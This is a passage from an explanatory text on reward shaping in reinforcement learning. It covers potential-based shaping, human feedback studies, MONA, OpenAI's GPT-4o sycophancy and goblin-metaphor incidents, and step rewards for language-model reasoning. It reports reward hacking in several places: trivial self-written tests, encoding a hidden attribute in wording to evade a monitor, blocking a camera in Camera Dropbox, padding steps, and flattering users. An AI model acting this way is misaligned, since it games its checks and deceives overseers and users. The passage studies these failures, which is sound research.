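r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

For the second, it is

r + γ[max Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)]

If both learners have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts and always differ by exactly Φ(s). Since that difference is the same for every action in a state, both learners choose each action with the same probability under almost all the usual selection methods.

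So the potential works as a first guess about how good each state is, which the agent gradually overrides with experience. The equivalence holds only for potentials that stay fixed. It is also less useful for neural networks because their initial estimates are hard to set directly, so an added reward may be the more practical way to supply the guess.

The ideal potential for a state is the return that the best policy would earn from it. Designers don't know this return, but they can estimate it. Klassen describes a grid from the 1999 paper in which every step gives a reward of −1 and moves sometimes go in the wrong direction, so the agent gets about 0.8 squares closer to the goal per step. A square eight steps from the goal gets a potential of −8/0.8 = −10. In another grid, the agent must collect four flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rises with each flag. Forbes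 and colleagues note that shaping made the agent learn this kind of task faster.

### A guaranteed term cannot repair a faulty reward

Adding a potential-based term is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged, even when that policy is bad. If blocking a ramp is the best policy for a traffic controller under the base reward, it remains best after the designer adds any potential-based term. Such a term also cannot make the agent prefer one of two policies that are equally good under the base reward, such as reasoning correctly in one language or in a mixture of two.

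The same conclusion follows from how Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues define a faulty reward. If a potential-based correction could turn the original reward into the true one, both would have the same optimal policies, and the original would not have been misspecified. Repairing a misspecified reward therefore requires a term that the theorem doesn't cover.

A potential-based term can still help when the reward is sound but the agent fails to learn from it, as happened on the large DoorKey grid. A designer can also combine a term that corrects the reward with a potential-based term that helps the agent learn. The potential-based term doesn't change the best behaviour, so the designer only needs to check whether the corrective term changes it in unintended ways.

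### Speed and direction of learning

The theorem does not cover how long an agent takes to find the optimal policy. A poor potential makes the agent explore in the wrong places. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe this damage as limited because the optimal policy does not change. But if training stops before the agent finds that policy, it is left with a worse one.

Even with a perfect potential, an agent can fail to learn the best behaviour in the time it has. Müller and Kudenko trained a Q-learning agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the best policy's true return from each square as the potential. With this potential, the best action in any square earns a combined reward of 0 and every other action earns less, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. Yet it failed to settle on the best route within 100,000 steps, whether its estimates all started at 1 or all started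 at −1.

If the estimates start at 1, every action, even the best, turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try them all, possibly many times. If they start at −1, almost any action turns out better than expected, so the agent keeps repeating whatever it tried first. When the estimates started at 0, the agent learned quickly but took much longer to become steady.

Müller and Kudenko propose adding the same constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. This keeps the ranking of those states and still guarantees that the best behaviour is unchanged, but it raises or lowers the reward for every step before the last by a fixed amount. The designer can choose the constant so that good steps bring more reward than the agent's starting estimates predict and bad steps bring less. In a grid where only reaching the goal was rewarded, the agent learned the best route within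 250,000 steps only when the constant matched the starting estimates.

In a second version of the grid, where each step gave a reward of −1, the matching constant made some runs succeed very quickly and others fail entirely. It lowered the potentials by about 20, so the agent received a bonus of roughly 20 whenever an episode ended, even if time had run out. In some runs the agent kept returning to a square where time had once run out.

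Discounting can also penalise progress. At γ = 0.99, a step from a potential of 100 to one of 101 adds 0.99 × 101 − 100 = −0.01 to the reward. A learner that explores little may then favour other actions.

Jeon, Heim and colleagues ran into this problem in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, where they trained a simulated humanoid robot to run. The base reward favoured following speed and turning commands and penalised jerky or strained movement. The researchers compared two ways of adding guidance on posture. One gave a bonus at every step for an upright body, a suitable height and well-placed legs. The other used the same quantities as potentials, so it rewarded improving them. Discounting made the potential-based version unstable, so they left γ out of the added term, although the agent still discounted at 0.99.

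The researchers acknowledge that this gives up the exact guarantee. By the calculation above, it amounts to adding 1% of the potential as a bonus at every step. For upright posture, that is 1/500 of the weight they gave the ordinary bonus, so the optimum probably moved very little.

The potential-based version learned only slightly faster than the ordinary one, although earlier studies on simpler tasks had reported much faster learning. Its main advantage was that it was much less sensitive to the weights, so the researchers had less tuning to do. This fits the theorem, because the weight of a potential-based term, unlike the weight of an ordinary bonus, cannot change the optimal policy.

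### Several agents

When several agents learn together, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. The usual standard is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based terms leave the set of equilibria unchanged. This is because, if we hold the other agents' policies fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and the telescoping sum applies.

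But a game can have several equilibria, and the added term can affect which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a game for two agents. The first agent chooses either a safe option with a reward of 9 or a risky one. If it takes the risk, each agent then picks one of two actions, and they receive 10 if their actions match and lose 10 if they don't. Taking the safe option is an equilibrium, and so are both ways of matching.

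Without an added term, the agents learned to match about 72% of the time. A potential that was highest after a match raised this to 100%. With a potential that was highest after a mismatch, the agents always ended up taking the safe option rather than learning to mismatch, because they had to give back the potential on the next step. But when the researchers gave a plain bonus of 30 for a mismatch and never took it back, the agents learned to mismatch on purpose, because the bonus outweighed the loss of 10.

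The misleading potential lowered the agents' payoff by only one point here, from 10 to 9. In a game whose equilibria differ more in payoff, it could lower the payoff far more without violating the theorem.

### Agents that cannot reach the optimum

The proof adds up the term over the agent's entire future, so it does not cover an agent that plans only a few steps ahead. If the agent plans d steps, the sum stops at

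γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀)

and the potential of the last state in the plan, s_d, depends on what the agent does. The term can therefore change its decision.

A potential can help an agent that plans only a few steps ahead. Suppose the simulated bird of Sorg, Singh and Lewis can see a worm six steps away but plans only two steps ahead. Every two-step plan earns a base reward of 0, so the bird has no reason to prefer one over another. If we give each position a potential equal to minus its walking distance from the worm, the bird prefers plans that end closer to the worm, and it eats more worms, which is what the designer counts. Jeon and colleagues make a similar point: with a well-chosen potential, an agent can discount the future much more heavily and still act well. But a badly chosen potential would mislead the bird at every step, and more experience would not help, because the bird's problem is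 short planning rather than wrong estimates.

A designer needs to know the walking distances to use this potential, but not to use the novelty bonus from Sorg, Singh and Lewis. That bonus is not guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged, but such a guarantee would have been little help to a bird that ate almost nothing with the base reward alone. The researchers could find the best weights only by trying different ones and counting the worms eaten, and they would have to search again for a bird with a better memory or longer plans.

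## What goes wrong when the bonus is a person's approval?

A person watching an agent can supply bonuses and penalties directly by praising some actions and scolding others. This saves the designer from writing a formula, but the agent may not use the praise as the person intended.

Suppose parents give their two-year-old a sweet for using the toilet. The child could conclude that using the toilet is the right thing to do, or that it is a good way to get sweets. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar example to distinguish two ways of learning from feedback.

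An agent can treat feedback as a *quantity to maximise*. It then adds up the feedback it expects over time, as it would any other reward, and picks the behaviour with the highest total. Or it can treat feedback as a *comment* on whether an action was right. It then considers many policies the teacher might want and updates the probability of each one:

probability of a policy after feedback ∝ probability before × probability of that feedback if the teacher wanted that policy

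The agent chooses the action that is most likely to be right, and the total amount of praise doesn't matter.

Both kinds of agent end up doing the same thing when a task involves only one choice, such as whether to press a lever, but they can differ when it takes several steps. Suppose an owner gives a dog a biscuit for every step along the path to the house. A dog that treats the biscuits as comments on its behavior walks to the house, but one that wants as many biscuits as possible walks back and forth on the path. This is a positive reward cycle, like the one that kept the bicycle program from its goal. Ho and colleagues looked for such cycles in people's feedback to find out which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach.

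### Training virtual dogs

The task used a three-by-three grid of tiles, with the dog in the bottom left corner and a house in the top right. A path ran up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles were a garden. Online participants had to teach the dog to reach the house along the path without entering the garden. After each of the dog's steps, they moved a slider with five marked points: a mild shock (−1), a scolding (−0.5), nothing (0), praise (0.5) and treats (1).

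In Experiment 1a, 39 people each responded to 24 single steps, which covered every possible move. A different dog took each step, so no dog had a history. The participants then judged whether a dog would prefer certain sequences of feedback to no feedback. For example, 35 of them thought it would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises. The researchers used these answers to check for cycles without assuming that one praise exactly makes up for one scolding. By their own judgement, 36 of the 39 participants had given feedback that contained a positive reward cycle.

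One loop took the dog up the path and back to the start through the garden. The participants' feedback for the loop's six steps added up to +1.20 on average. Without discounting, potential-based feedback would have added up to zero.

Most participants used one of two strategies. Fifteen tended to reward correct steps and punish wrong ones. Sixteen rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even if it was walking away from the house, so it could have collected rewards without entering the garden. Eleven of these sixteen had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so most had understood the goal.

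Scolding and praise are things people say, so the slider itself might have encouraged participants to comment. In Experiment 1b, 40 people therefore used a scale with only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub and biscuit), and another 40 used one with only scolding and praise. In the first group, 36 people gave feedback with a positive cycle, as did 35 in the second.

### Do teachers change their feedback?

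A teacher could remove the cycle by praising every step at first and stopping once the dog knows the way. In Experiment 2a, 37 people taught a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog improved on a fixed schedule whatever they did, walked perfectly on days 6 and 7, and took the six-step loop on day 8. Their feedback for the loop still totaled +0.67 on average. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier report of the same experiment by Ho, Littman and colleagues, gives a positive total for 24 of the 37.

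In Experiment 2b, 41 people saw seven perfect days before the loop. The average total was no longer reliably different from zero, but participants still rewarded the correct steps, so other cycles may have remained, such as walking back and forth on the path.

In Experiment 3, the learners were programs that responded to the feedback. The experiment had three versions with 180 participants each, and every participant taught one of six programs. Four of the programs maximised feedback and two treated it as a comment. Participants expected a bonus based on how well their learner did afterwards.

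With all six programs, people taught the learner to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at getting it to enter the house when the program treated feedback as a comment. The programs that maximised feedback often stayed outside and collected more rewards, even though they could learn the task. In simulations, all six programs learned it from a teacher that gave a large reward for entering the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden.

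The participants did not switch to that kind of teaching. They rewarded the intermediate steps at least as much when a learner was exploiting those rewards. In the first version, they gave slightly more reward to the programs that planned ahead using a map of the grid, which were better at exploiting the rewards. The third version replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet, and teachers again failed to cut their rewards.

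Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards mainly to communicate. The participants may also not have understood why the learner kept circling, since they had only ten short days and nobody explained it. Either way, a developer cannot count on teachers to notice a cycle and remove it. The problem was worse with more capable learners, as in the traffic simulation, where only the larger networks learned to block the ramp.

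### Four ways to combine feedback with a task reward

Unlike the virtual dogs, whose only reward was their teacher's feedback, the agents in Knox and Stone's (2012) *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* also had a task reward. A person first trained an agent by pressing one button for approval and another for disapproval. From these presses, a method called TAMER learned a model Ĥ(s,a), which predicts how much the person would approve of action a in state s. Knox and Stone then compared four ways of using Ĥ to help an agent learn from the task reward. In the table, R is the task reward, Q is the agent's estimate of the return from an action, and β is the weight on the human model.

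| Method | Formula | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | R′(s,a) = R(s,a) + βĤ(s,a) | In the reward |
| Q augmentation | Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a) | In learning and in choosing actions |
| Action biasing | Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) + βĤ(s,a) | Only in choosing actions |
| Control sharing | With probability min(β, 1), take the action with the highest Ĥ | Only in choosing actions |

Under control sharing, the agent otherwise chooses as it normally would. In every method except Q augmentation, β shrank after each episode.

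One of the two tasks was mountain car, where the agent has to get a car up a hill and loses 1 for every step it takes. The other was cart pole, where the agent moves a cart to balance a pole and earns 1 for every step the pole stays up. Knox and Stone wanted a combined agent to beat both an agent that used only the task reward and one that used only Ĥ, over the whole run and also at the end.

Action biasing and control sharing met this standard on both tasks. Q augmentation met it only on cart pole, where it earned less than the other two. Reward shaping did better than the task reward alone in mountain car but made no significant difference in cart pole, even with the best weight the researchers tried. Action biasing and control sharing were also the safest choices when the researchers varied β.

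Knox and Stone's explanation is that reward shaping influences what the agent tries only indirectly, by interfering with the reward it learns from. Action biasing lets the person influence what the agent tries directly, while the agent still learns accurate values for the task. PIES, the later method for arbitrary advice, works the same way.

A trainer who approves of a step usually has its later effects in mind, so approval is more like an estimate of the return than a reward for that one step. If the agent adds up approval over many steps, it counts some of those effects repeatedly.

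In another test, the trainer could step in while the agent was already learning from the task reward. The weight on Ĥ rose in situations like those where the trainer had recently given feedback, and it faded when the trainer stopped. Action biasing and control sharing again seemed to help, but three runs per condition were too few to establish statistical significance.

The evidence is also limited because both tasks are small and few people trained the models. Two trainers provided the mountain car models, and one of the researchers trained the cart pole model. Knox and Stone also defined good behaviour by the task reward, so they used feedback to guide learning, not to correct that reward. If the task reward is faulty, an agent whose β fades to zero eventually learns from it alone, regardless of the trainer's objections.

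### COACH: feedback relative to what the agent already does

People's comments also depend on how the learner has behaved so far. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had participants train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain tiles. They told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. A bad dog walked straight across the forbidden tiles, an alright dog took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each dog behaved as described for two rounds, and then every dog took the detour.

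On a scale from −50 to 50, the average response to the first step of that detour was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. No fixed reward for that step could match all three averages.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better or worse it is than the agent's current policy:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

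Here Q(s,a) is the expected return from the action, as before, and V(s) is the expected return from following the current policy. Suppose the expected return is 6 for the detour, 10 for the shortest permitted route and 2 for the forbidden route. The detour then has an advantage of 4 for a dog that usually takes the forbidden route, −4 for one that usually takes the shortest permitted route, and 0 for one that already takes the detour. This fits the way praise tends to decrease as a learner improves, but it doesn't explain why participants criticised dogs that had been taking the detour all along.

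The researchers' method, *Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans* (COACH), makes an action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback. It doesn't predict future feedback or try to collect as much as possible. If the feedback equals the advantage, COACH converges to a policy that no small adjustment can improve. The trainer can also stop praising a behaviour once the agent has learned it, because silence leaves the policy unchanged, whereas an agent that maximises feedback would lose reward.

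One of the researchers used COACH to train a small wheeled robot with a camera. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, which picks the action with the highest predicted approval, the robot learned only the three that did not require building on earlier training.

A separate demonstration showed how praising a behaviour can cause TAMER to unlearn it. The trainer used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. Shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward, which was less than it had received before. The predicted approval for staying then fell below that for driving, and the robot drove off. With COACH, any reward for staying would have made staying more likely. These trials involved one robot and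 an expert trainer, so they don't show how well COACH works for people who don't know the method.

### Policy Shaping: feedback as a label

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, use feedback to estimate which action is right. Each time the agent acts, a person may label the action "right" or "wrong", and each label is correct with probability C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is

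C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one "right" label gives a probability of 0.80, two give 0.94 and three give 0.98. With C = 0.5, the labels are no better than chance and the probability stays at 0.5. In their experiments, the researchers used a version of this formula that assumes only one action is right in each state.

The agent uses the task reward to estimate separately how likely each action is to be the best. It multiplies the two probabilities for each action and uses the results to choose an action. More labels therefore increase the person's influence, but the agent never receives the labels as reward.

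Griffith and colleagues tested the method on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, using simulated labels instead of labels from real people. In the table, 0 means the agent did no better than without feedback, and 1 is the maximum possible score.

| Labels | Game | Reward shaping | Action biasing | Control sharing | Policy Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
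| | Frogger | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| Half of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.17 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.13 |
| | Frogger | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.47 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.01 |
| | Frogger | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.02 |

Policy Shaping was clearly best when the labels were perfect and did almost no harm when they were close to random. But the researchers gave it the true value of C, while the other methods kept settings tuned for perfect labels. In a follow-up test, action biasing did better with unreliable labels when the researchers gave each label a smaller value, so tuning explains part of the gap. With real people, C is unknown, and an agent that overestimates it can settle on a worse policy.

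Reward shaping could also trap the agent in an endless loop when labels were rare or unreliable. In Frogger, the researchers could prevent this only by making each label worth no more than 1 point, when winning earned 500. In Pac-Man, the agent went back and forth between neighbouring squares until a ghost came near.

### MONA: approval without planning for later reward

Reward cycles require an agent that values future feedback, so one way to prevent them is to have the agent consider only the feedback for its next step. Ho and colleagues point out that this limits what the agent can learn about later actions. The person giving the feedback then has to look ahead for the agent.

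Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose this division of labour for AI systems that might find strategies people don't understand. The name stands for *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. An overseer, who may be a person or a model, judges how useful each action is likely to be for the rest of the task. The agent then chooses the action with the highest

immediate reward + approval

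and ignores any reward that comes later. Farquhar and colleagues describe the approval as a kind of reward shaping. The aim is to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, where an agent earns a high return through several steps that only work together. If the overseer doesn't see why the preparatory step is useful, the agent has no reason to take it.

They tested this in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for correct tests and for code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, so almost any code would pass. With MONA, the model's code scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of thorough ones.

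In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected each loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to encode nationality in its wording. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its results.

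Both methods used the same rewards in these two settings. They differed only in whether the reward for the final step also influenced how the model learned to take the earlier step.

The last setting, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid where the agent earned a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected this, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. An agent that planned far ahead learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box as intended.

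In Camera Dropbox, how far ahead the agent plans matters as much as the added term. Apart from a small penalty for each step, honest play earns 1 and blocking the camera earns 2. If the approval were a potential-based term, it would cancel out for an agent that planned over the whole episode, and blocking the camera would still be best. An agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't count the reward from the second box. Its choice depends on the approval for the next step, so the overseer can steer it away from the camera.

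### What MONA costs and what it leaves unsolved

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less of the reward its designers measure, because it doesn't maximise the total. It will also miss good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later called it brilliant. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn it. In January 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They expected this to become harder as systems grew more capable.

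Approval can also be wrong. In Camera Dropbox, the researchers added random errors to the overseer's judgements. The agent then had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but when it planned too far ahead, it started blocking the camera again. Even with large errors, the researchers could still find a planning length that gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

MONA also doesn't stop an agent from winning approval in a single step. A model can flatter the person who rates its answer, a risk with approval-based rewards such as the thumbs-up ratings OpenAI used in training ChatGPT. In the programming task, the model could write code that simply returned the answers its tests expected. Farquhar and colleagues recommend dividing tasks into steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. They add that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee good behaviour,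 since a model may have learned to pursue a harmful plan in some other way.

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In a variation of the loan task, the researchers passed each rewritten application to a fixed copy of a model and based the approval on its decision. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its wording, because this led the fixed model to make more accurate decisions. At the extreme, an overseer who waits for the final result and bases approval on it has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

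Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined what happens when a trained model supplies the approval. In the original researchers' released data, a neural network trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases. With MONA and exact approval, it never blocked the camera and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the exact approval with the difference between an action's predicted chance of leading to the intended behaviour and its predicted chance of leading to a blocked camera. The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

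Heath attributes the agent's poor performance to too little training. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that rarely completes the task has little chance to exploit it, so the absence of blocked cameras is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath's approval model also learned from examples in which the camera was blocked. MONA was designed for an overseer who can't recognise the trick, and that overseer could not have provided those examples.

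## What happened when reward terms were added in training language models?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Within days, OpenAI found that the model had started to flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

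In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI said the update combined the new reward with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

New reward terms can together outweigh the primary reward even if neither does alone and the primary reward is unchanged. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and two new terms each score the flattering answer 0.6 higher. With either term alone, the frank answer still scores 0.4 higher overall, so a developer who tests the terms one at a time sees no problem. With both, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher. OpenAI's weights are not public, and some of the changes in its update were not rewards, so this is only one way in which harmless-looking changes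 could have combined.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured flattery. It also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the new reward had trained the model to win, so a model could pass because it flattered users.

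Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery, which OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for. OpenAI released the update despite their unease because the results from users were good. It later called this the wrong decision and added tests for flattery to its release process.

OpenAI calls this diagnosis an "early assessment" and says only that each change may have played a part. It does not report retraining the model without the new reward, so we cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), points out that such accounts leave the mechanism unresolved. A reward model, which learns to score answers from human judgements, could pick up a preference for agreement from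 those judgements. The preference could also grow later, as training optimizes more strongly for a fixed reward. The paper proves that this second effect occurs when flattering answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers the language model gives before that training.

Models can also learn to flatter before reinforcement learning begins. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured several kinds of flattery at successive stages of training in several families of models. Flattery generally rose most during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate chosen examples, though some kinds were common before that stage.

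To reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, OpenAI scored responses for it and used the score as a reward signal in training, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the model's release. In the report it published with the model, OpenAI says it made significant advances in minimising sycophancy. A lower sycophancy score should still be checked by other means, because penalising the visible signs of a fault can make the fault harder to detect without removing it.

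### A reward for playfulness and a habit of goblins

A year after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of using metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures to a specific reward. The reward was meant to encourage the style of "Nerdy", a personality users could select that instructed the model to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge, but it also favoured creature metaphors.

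OpenAI first clearly saw the pattern after it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. By GPT-5.4, the source was easier to find. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers that mentioned the creatures. This explained the habit in the Nerdy personality but not elsewhere. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only when the prompt was used.

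Training rewarded playful answers, some of which happened to mention goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. OpenAI then reused some of the model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on those examples became more likely to mention goblins, and its answers could also become examples, which could strengthen the habit further.

This loop can sustain a habit after the reward that started it is gone. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI found many examples with these words in its fine-tuning data, where raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often. Setting the reward's weight to zero would not have removed the habit, because the model could still learn it by imitating the examples. OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered its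 training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning the creatures to Codex, its coding tool.

The evidence here is stronger than in the GPT-4o case because OpenAI identified the reward and showed which answers it favoured. It is still an inference that the reward caused the spread, based on two rates that rose together. OpenAI reports no training run without the reward, which would show whether the spread happened anyway.

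### Rewards for reasoning steps

Researchers have made cleaner comparisons with smaller models, which they can train several times while changing only the reward. Many of them studied whether a model learns to reason better when rewarded for good intermediate steps as well as for the right answer.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems. A correct final answer added 5 to the reward. A second model scored each step of the solution between 0 and 1, and the reward also included the sum of those scores.

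The model learned to write more steps. In one example, it began with ordinary steps, such as finding a formula, then kept adding empty ones, some only a single word long. The empty steps shown earned between 0.12 and 0.20 each, and the whole solution earned 146. At 0.13 per step, 39 empty steps earn more than a correct answer.

The scoring model gave some reward to empty steps partly because of how it was trained. The researchers had labelled a step correct if at least one of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. An empty step that follows good ones can easily pass this test because it doesn't prevent a correct answer.

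The researchers tried two repairs. One, called *Clip*, subtracts a threshold from every step's score and sets any positive result to zero. Good steps then earn nothing and bad ones lose reward, so extra steps cannot add to the total. The other, called *Delta*, replaces each step's score with

score of this step − score of the next step

and drops the score of the last step. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

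| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer + step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer + step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answer + step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answer + step scores with both | 31.4% |

The figure for unrepaired step scores comes from the first of five passes through the data, because the model got much worse in later passes. In the same tests, normalising the step scores only delayed the decline. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

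Delta resembles potential-based shaping because intermediate scores cancel. But in potential-based shaping, the remaining sum depends only on where the agent starts. With Delta, the rewards from any step onwards add up to that step's score, which depends on what the model writes there. Delta can therefore favour a worse step. With a weight of 1 on step scores and 5 on success, a step that scores 0.5 higher can make up for a chance of success that is 10 percentage points lower. The model can gain this advantage only once, however, so Delta gives it no reason to pad its solution.

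With both repairs, the step scores improved results by less than one percentage point over the reward for correct answers alone. In further tests on models with up to 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), the repaired scores improved on that reward in all but one comparison.

Later experiments found similar padding in longer tasks. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates to edit film trailers, which meant choosing shots, ordering them, setting the cuts and adding sound and transitions. Adding sound and transitions, a task called Fine Cut, takes the most turns. The agent could use tools to inspect the footage. In one group of runs, it earned reward only for the finished edit. In another, a language model also scored every turn, and the researchers added those scores to the reward with a fixed weight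 of 0.5. In a third, they kept the weight at 0.5 for the first 20 updates and then lowered it to zero over the next ten.

| | Finished edit only | Fixed weight | Weight faded to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on all tasks | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Score on Fine Cut | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Attempts that hit a limit | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

The scores for individual turns encouraged the agent to look at the footage and check its work, which helped at first. When the weight on these scores was fixed, the agent kept gathering evidence and often ran out of turns before delivering anything. Its reward for individual turns kept rising after update 30, while its reward for the finished edit fell.

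Even the fixed weight helped on Fine Cut. When only the finished edit earns reward, every turn in an attempt gets the same credit. Zhao and colleagues found that attempts at Fine Cut mixed good and bad turns much more than attempts at the other tasks did, so a single score gave the agent less information about which turns to repeat.

Fading the weight worked well here, but the researchers chose when to fade it after seeing when training with a fixed weight went wrong. They tested each trained agent four times, which reduces noise in the test results but doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

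A bonus meant to reward quality can also end up rewarding quantity when the model being trained is itself a judge. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to criticise answers and rewarded it for matching people's criticisms. The bonus was first based on how many of the human points the model covered, and the model learned to write too many criticisms. The researchers then used a measure that also took irrelevant points into account. Late in training, the model repeated identical criticisms, which raised this bonus while the reward for its final judgements fell. The researchers then told the grader to check for repetition first.

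Step rewards sometimes fail even when the model doesn't obviously exploit them. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested different ways of dividing reasoning into steps and combining the rewards, with scores from language models, fixed rules and measures of uncertainty. None provided a useful learning signal for any of three model sizes on either of two datasets.

### Step rewards that worked

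Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, had more success with a single score for a model's entire reasoning. They collected pairs of solutions to the same problem and had a language model judge which was better reasoned, using criteria such as avoiding redundant checks and staying on the problem. They then trained a reward model to predict these judgements.

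Both solutions in each pair had the correct final answer, so the reward model had to learn something other than correctness, which the base reward already covered. Adding its score to training raised performance by up to 3.9%. Because the score applies to the whole solution, a model cannot earn it again by adding a step. The model could still learn to produce reasoning that only looks good to the judge.

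*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, with a bonus for actions that improved its answer. The model could write code to crop an image or zoom in, which sometimes helped and sometimes misled it. It answered before and after using the code, and each answer scored 1 if right and −1 if wrong. The bonus was the second score minus the first, so using the code earned 2 if it corrected a wrong answer and 0 if the answer was right both times.

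Because the first score is subtracted, the model gains nothing by writing down its conclusion before it uses the code, which raises both scores. But a model could still increase the difference by reasoning badly at first. The reward for the final answer would not discourage this as long as the model got the answer right in the end.

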